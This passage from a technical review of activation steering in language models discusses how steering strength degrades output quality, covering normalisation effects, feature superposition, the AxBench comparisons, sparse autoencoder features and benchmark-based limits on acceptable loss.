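This shrinking does not depend on v being constant, because an input-dependent edit that moved x by 50 in a perpendicular direction would shrink x just as much. The damage depends on the direction of v as well as its length. If v pointed the same way as x, normalisation would remove v's effect entirely.

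### Unusual activations and overlapping features

A large shift can also push neurons outside their normal working range, leaving some active on every input and others always silent.

Image generators provide some evidence of this kind of damage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Cassano and colleagues shifted activations to stop a generator from drawing a particular concept. At the median strength, between 45% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the method. Between 43% and 61% of the images had visible flaws, compared with 1% or 2% without the edit. Weaker edits did not always remove the concept. Unusual activations aren't always harmful, as the earlier experiments on pronouns showed, but here they appeared together with the damage.

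A vector can also activate features unrelated to the intended behaviour. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose an unrelated feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with v, and the neuron that detects it is inactive for values below 1. A vector of length 5 adds 0.5 along that direction, which is too little to activate the neuron, but a vector of length 50 adds 5, which is enough. Shi and colleagues explain that nonlinear layers can suppress this interference when it is small and rare. But a strong steering vector makes it large, and a constant one adds it at every steered token.

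However, the cosine between two vectors is a poor guide to how much steering one behaviour will affect another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how steering four models towards each of seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user), changed the other six. Every vector was a fifth as long as the average activation at its layer. The cosine between two behaviours' vectors had a correlation of 0.29 with the change in the other behaviour. When signs were ignored, the correlation fell to 0.04, so the cosine weakly predicted which way the other behaviour would move and barely predicted how far.

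### Wanted effect and usable output on one scale

Xu and colleagues measured what happens as strength grows, for weight edits as well as vectors. For each prompt, they took two matched answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. Let P₊ be the probability the model gives to the answer that shows the desired concept, and P₋ the probability it gives to the other. They define

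preference = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility = ln((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference measures the wanted effect, and utility is meant to measure whether the model still writes a usable answer of either kind. These made-up probabilities, which are far higher than a model would give to whole reviews, show how the two can separate:

| Steering | P₊ | P₋ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.4 |
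| Moderate | 0.54 | 0.06 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2.2 | −1.4 |

Strong steering favours the positive review no more than moderate steering does, but it moves most of the probability to other text. That text could be nonsense or a good review in different words. The measure doesn't distinguish between these, so it may overstate the damage.

Xu and colleagues tested steering vectors, LoRAs and direct changes to one MLP's output matrix in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. They multiplied each trained edit by a range of strengths, and all three kinds showed the same trade-off between preference and utility, with similar curves. Preference rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest at or near zero strength, fell as the strength grew in either direction, and eventually levelled off too.

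Xu and colleagues explain the curves by assuming that normal activations lie near a low-dimensional region, or manifold, and that later layers work less reliably away from it. They represent this loss of reliability by a factor

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

where m is the strength, and m₀, L and p take separate fitted values for positive and negative strengths. In their model, utility is a constant times D(m), and preference is a straight line in m times D(m), each with an added offset. The fitted curves usually accounted for more than 95% of the variation.

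The good fit isn't strong evidence for the manifold, because Xu and colleagues didn't measure how far activations moved from it. Normalisation alone can produce the same formula. If v is perpendicular to x, the part of the normalised activation that comes from x is

|x| / √(|x|² + m²|v|²) = (1 + m²|v|²/|x|²)^(−1/2)

This factor is D(m) with m₀ = 0, L = |x|²/|v|² and p = 1/2. The vector's contribution is proportional to m times the same factor, so it grows linearly at first and then levels off, as preference did. Real models have many more layers between the edit and the output, but the shrinking of x could largely account for the curves.

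### Steering, prompting and LoRA on AxBench

Log-odds don't directly measure how well a model answers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, instead had models write full answers that brought in one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while following an unrelated instruction. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

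3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A steering method therefore scores zero if the model expresses the concept but stops following the instruction.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five others. The table averages their results over two layers in each model:

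| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation by combining a few directions from a large collection. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers can use it as a steering vector.

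For every steering method, instruction-following fell steadily as strength rose. In the earlier layer of each model, the concept score rose at first and then fell, so too much strength also weakened the intended effect.

During training, ReFT-r1 varies the strength of its vector according to how well the text matches it. In the steering test, Wu and colleagues instead added this vector at a fixed strength, as they did with the difference between averages. The ReFT-r1 vector still scored more than twice as high as the difference between averages. It also had the highest concept score of the steering methods at any given level of instruction-following. The damage that comes with a given effect therefore depends heavily on the vector's direction.

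Xu and colleagues also found that better training can reduce the damage done by a constant vector. Their method, SPLIT, trains the model to keep both matched answers probable and adds a penalty whenever the preference between them falls below a chosen margin. On ten AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 9B, a SPLIT vector scored 1.65, an ordinarily trained vector 1.45, and a vector computed as a difference between averages 1.06. A LoRA and a change to an MLP matrix, trained with SPLIT, scored 1.64 and 1.62. With only 80 test prompts, the differences among the three SPLIT edits are too small to matter. These scores can't be compared with those in the table, because Xu and colleagues used other prompts and another judge, and even the unsteered model scored 0.50.

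### A later test of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoder features scored low partly because Wu and colleagues chose them using automatically written descriptions, which can be wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead chose features using posts from the Stack Exchange forums, which users had tagged by topic. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and mostly inactive on others, then kept only those that also did well on a measure of steering ability. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA score but remained below prompting.

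The comparison with LoRA is biased towards the autoencoders, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of training LoRAs for their own concepts, and selected their features partly for how well those features steer. They also suggest that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the improvement. Shi and colleagues conclude more narrowly that a steering score measures a set of features together with the procedure for selecting them.

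Jørgensen and Hansen's re-evaluation also used a slightly different edit, which set a feature to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount. If the target is 300 and the feature has a value of 50 at some token, the edit adds 250 times the feature's direction. The size of the shift therefore depends on the input, but it is often the full 300 because most features are inactive at most tokens.

### Fixing the acceptable loss in advance

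AxBench uses the steering strength that best balances effect and quality. A developer may prefer to set a limit on the damage first, then find how much steering stays within it. Raj did this for seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using vectors built with Panickssery and colleagues' method.

Raj chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most in the two directions combined. He first tested every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, then nine layers around the best one at strengths from −2 to 2. The chosen layer was near the middle of the Llama and Mistral models and about two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5. Because Raj made this choice before looking at any loss of ability, a neighbouring layer could offer a better compromise between changing the behaviour and preserving ability.

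At that layer, Raj tested each strength on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). Raj set the acceptable loss at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A strength passed only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within that limit on all three benchmarks. Raj kept the passing strength with the largest effect on behaviour, or zero if no other strength helped, then tested it on new questions without further adjustment.

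With seven behaviours, four models and two directions, there were 56 cases for each limit:

| Acceptable loss | Cases with a nonzero strength | Passed both held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

The effect on behaviour averaged 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Under the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings still changed the behaviour as intended, but only 9 stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions.

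Part of that failure comes from sampling error. Suppose steering changes whether 4% of 1,500 answers are right, with as many gained as lost. Accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence interval for the change extends to a loss of about 1 percentage point. A harmless setting could therefore pass on one set of questions and fail on another. Raj acknowledges that sampling uncertainty may explain many failures under the strictest limit.

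Settings that passed these benchmarks could still damage other abilities. Those chosen under the 3-point limit lowered accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems by an average of 10.2 points, though with 64 questions the drop was clearly larger than chance in only 14 of the 56 cases. They also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. A mathematical solution takes many tokens, and the vector acts on each one, whereas a multiple-choice answer takes only one. If steering added a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at every token, about 10% of 100-token solutions would fail.

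In tests with longer answers, steering Llama 3.1 8B away from refusal left 7 of 24 answers unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and steering it towards hallucination (making things up) left 5 of 24 unfinished. Across all four models, a language model rated hallucination at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Steering meant to reduce hallucination therefore slightly increased it, perhaps because general damage to the model outweighed the intended effect.

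### Separating size from constancy

The total damage from a shift depends on how much it harms each input and how many inputs it reaches. Shrinking, unusual activations and overlap with other features affect the harm to each input, and all three can occur with any large shift, constant or not. A constant shift also reaches inputs where it isn't needed. Suppose a vector lowers accuracy by 10 points wherever it is added, and only one prompt in ten requires it. Adding it to every prompt lowers overall accuracy by 10 points. A perfect gate, which adds the vector only where it is needed, would reduce the overall loss to 1 point, but accuracy on those prompts would still fall by 10 points.

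Raj's benchmark questions generally don't call for any of the steered behaviours, so a perfect gate could have avoided most of that damage. The damage still depended heavily on the vector's size. Across the 56 cases, the loss in predicting Wikipedia text had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the vector's length relative to the average activation. On AxBench, every prompt calls for the concept, so the loss there can't come from steering the wrong prompts. It may come from steering words that didn't need to change within an answer.

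Xu and colleagues' weight edits suggest that damage doesn't require a constant shift. Utility fell when they used LoRAs, whose shifts can vary with the input. But they didn't train the LoRAs to leave the model's behaviour unchanged on any prompts, and they don't report how much of each LoRA's shift was constant. Equal strengths also needn't produce shifts of equal length. Sun and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle the question either, because their input-dependent edits also targeted selected heads and neurons.

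In a more selective edit, Cassano and colleagues used the autoencoder only to detect which image patches contained the unwanted concept, then replaced those patches. The share of flawed images from one method fell from 57% to 16%. This fits the idea that selective editing does less damage, but they had also switched from a shift to a different kind of edit.

A cleaner experiment would add the same vector at the same strength with and without a gate, then measure ability separately on prompts that call for the behaviour and prompts that don't. Random vectors of the same length would show how much damage comes from length alone, and any extra loss from the steering vector would come from its direction. Raj made 20 such vectors for each of 109 settings and found that they hardly changed the target behaviours, but didn't compare their effects on the ability benchmarks.
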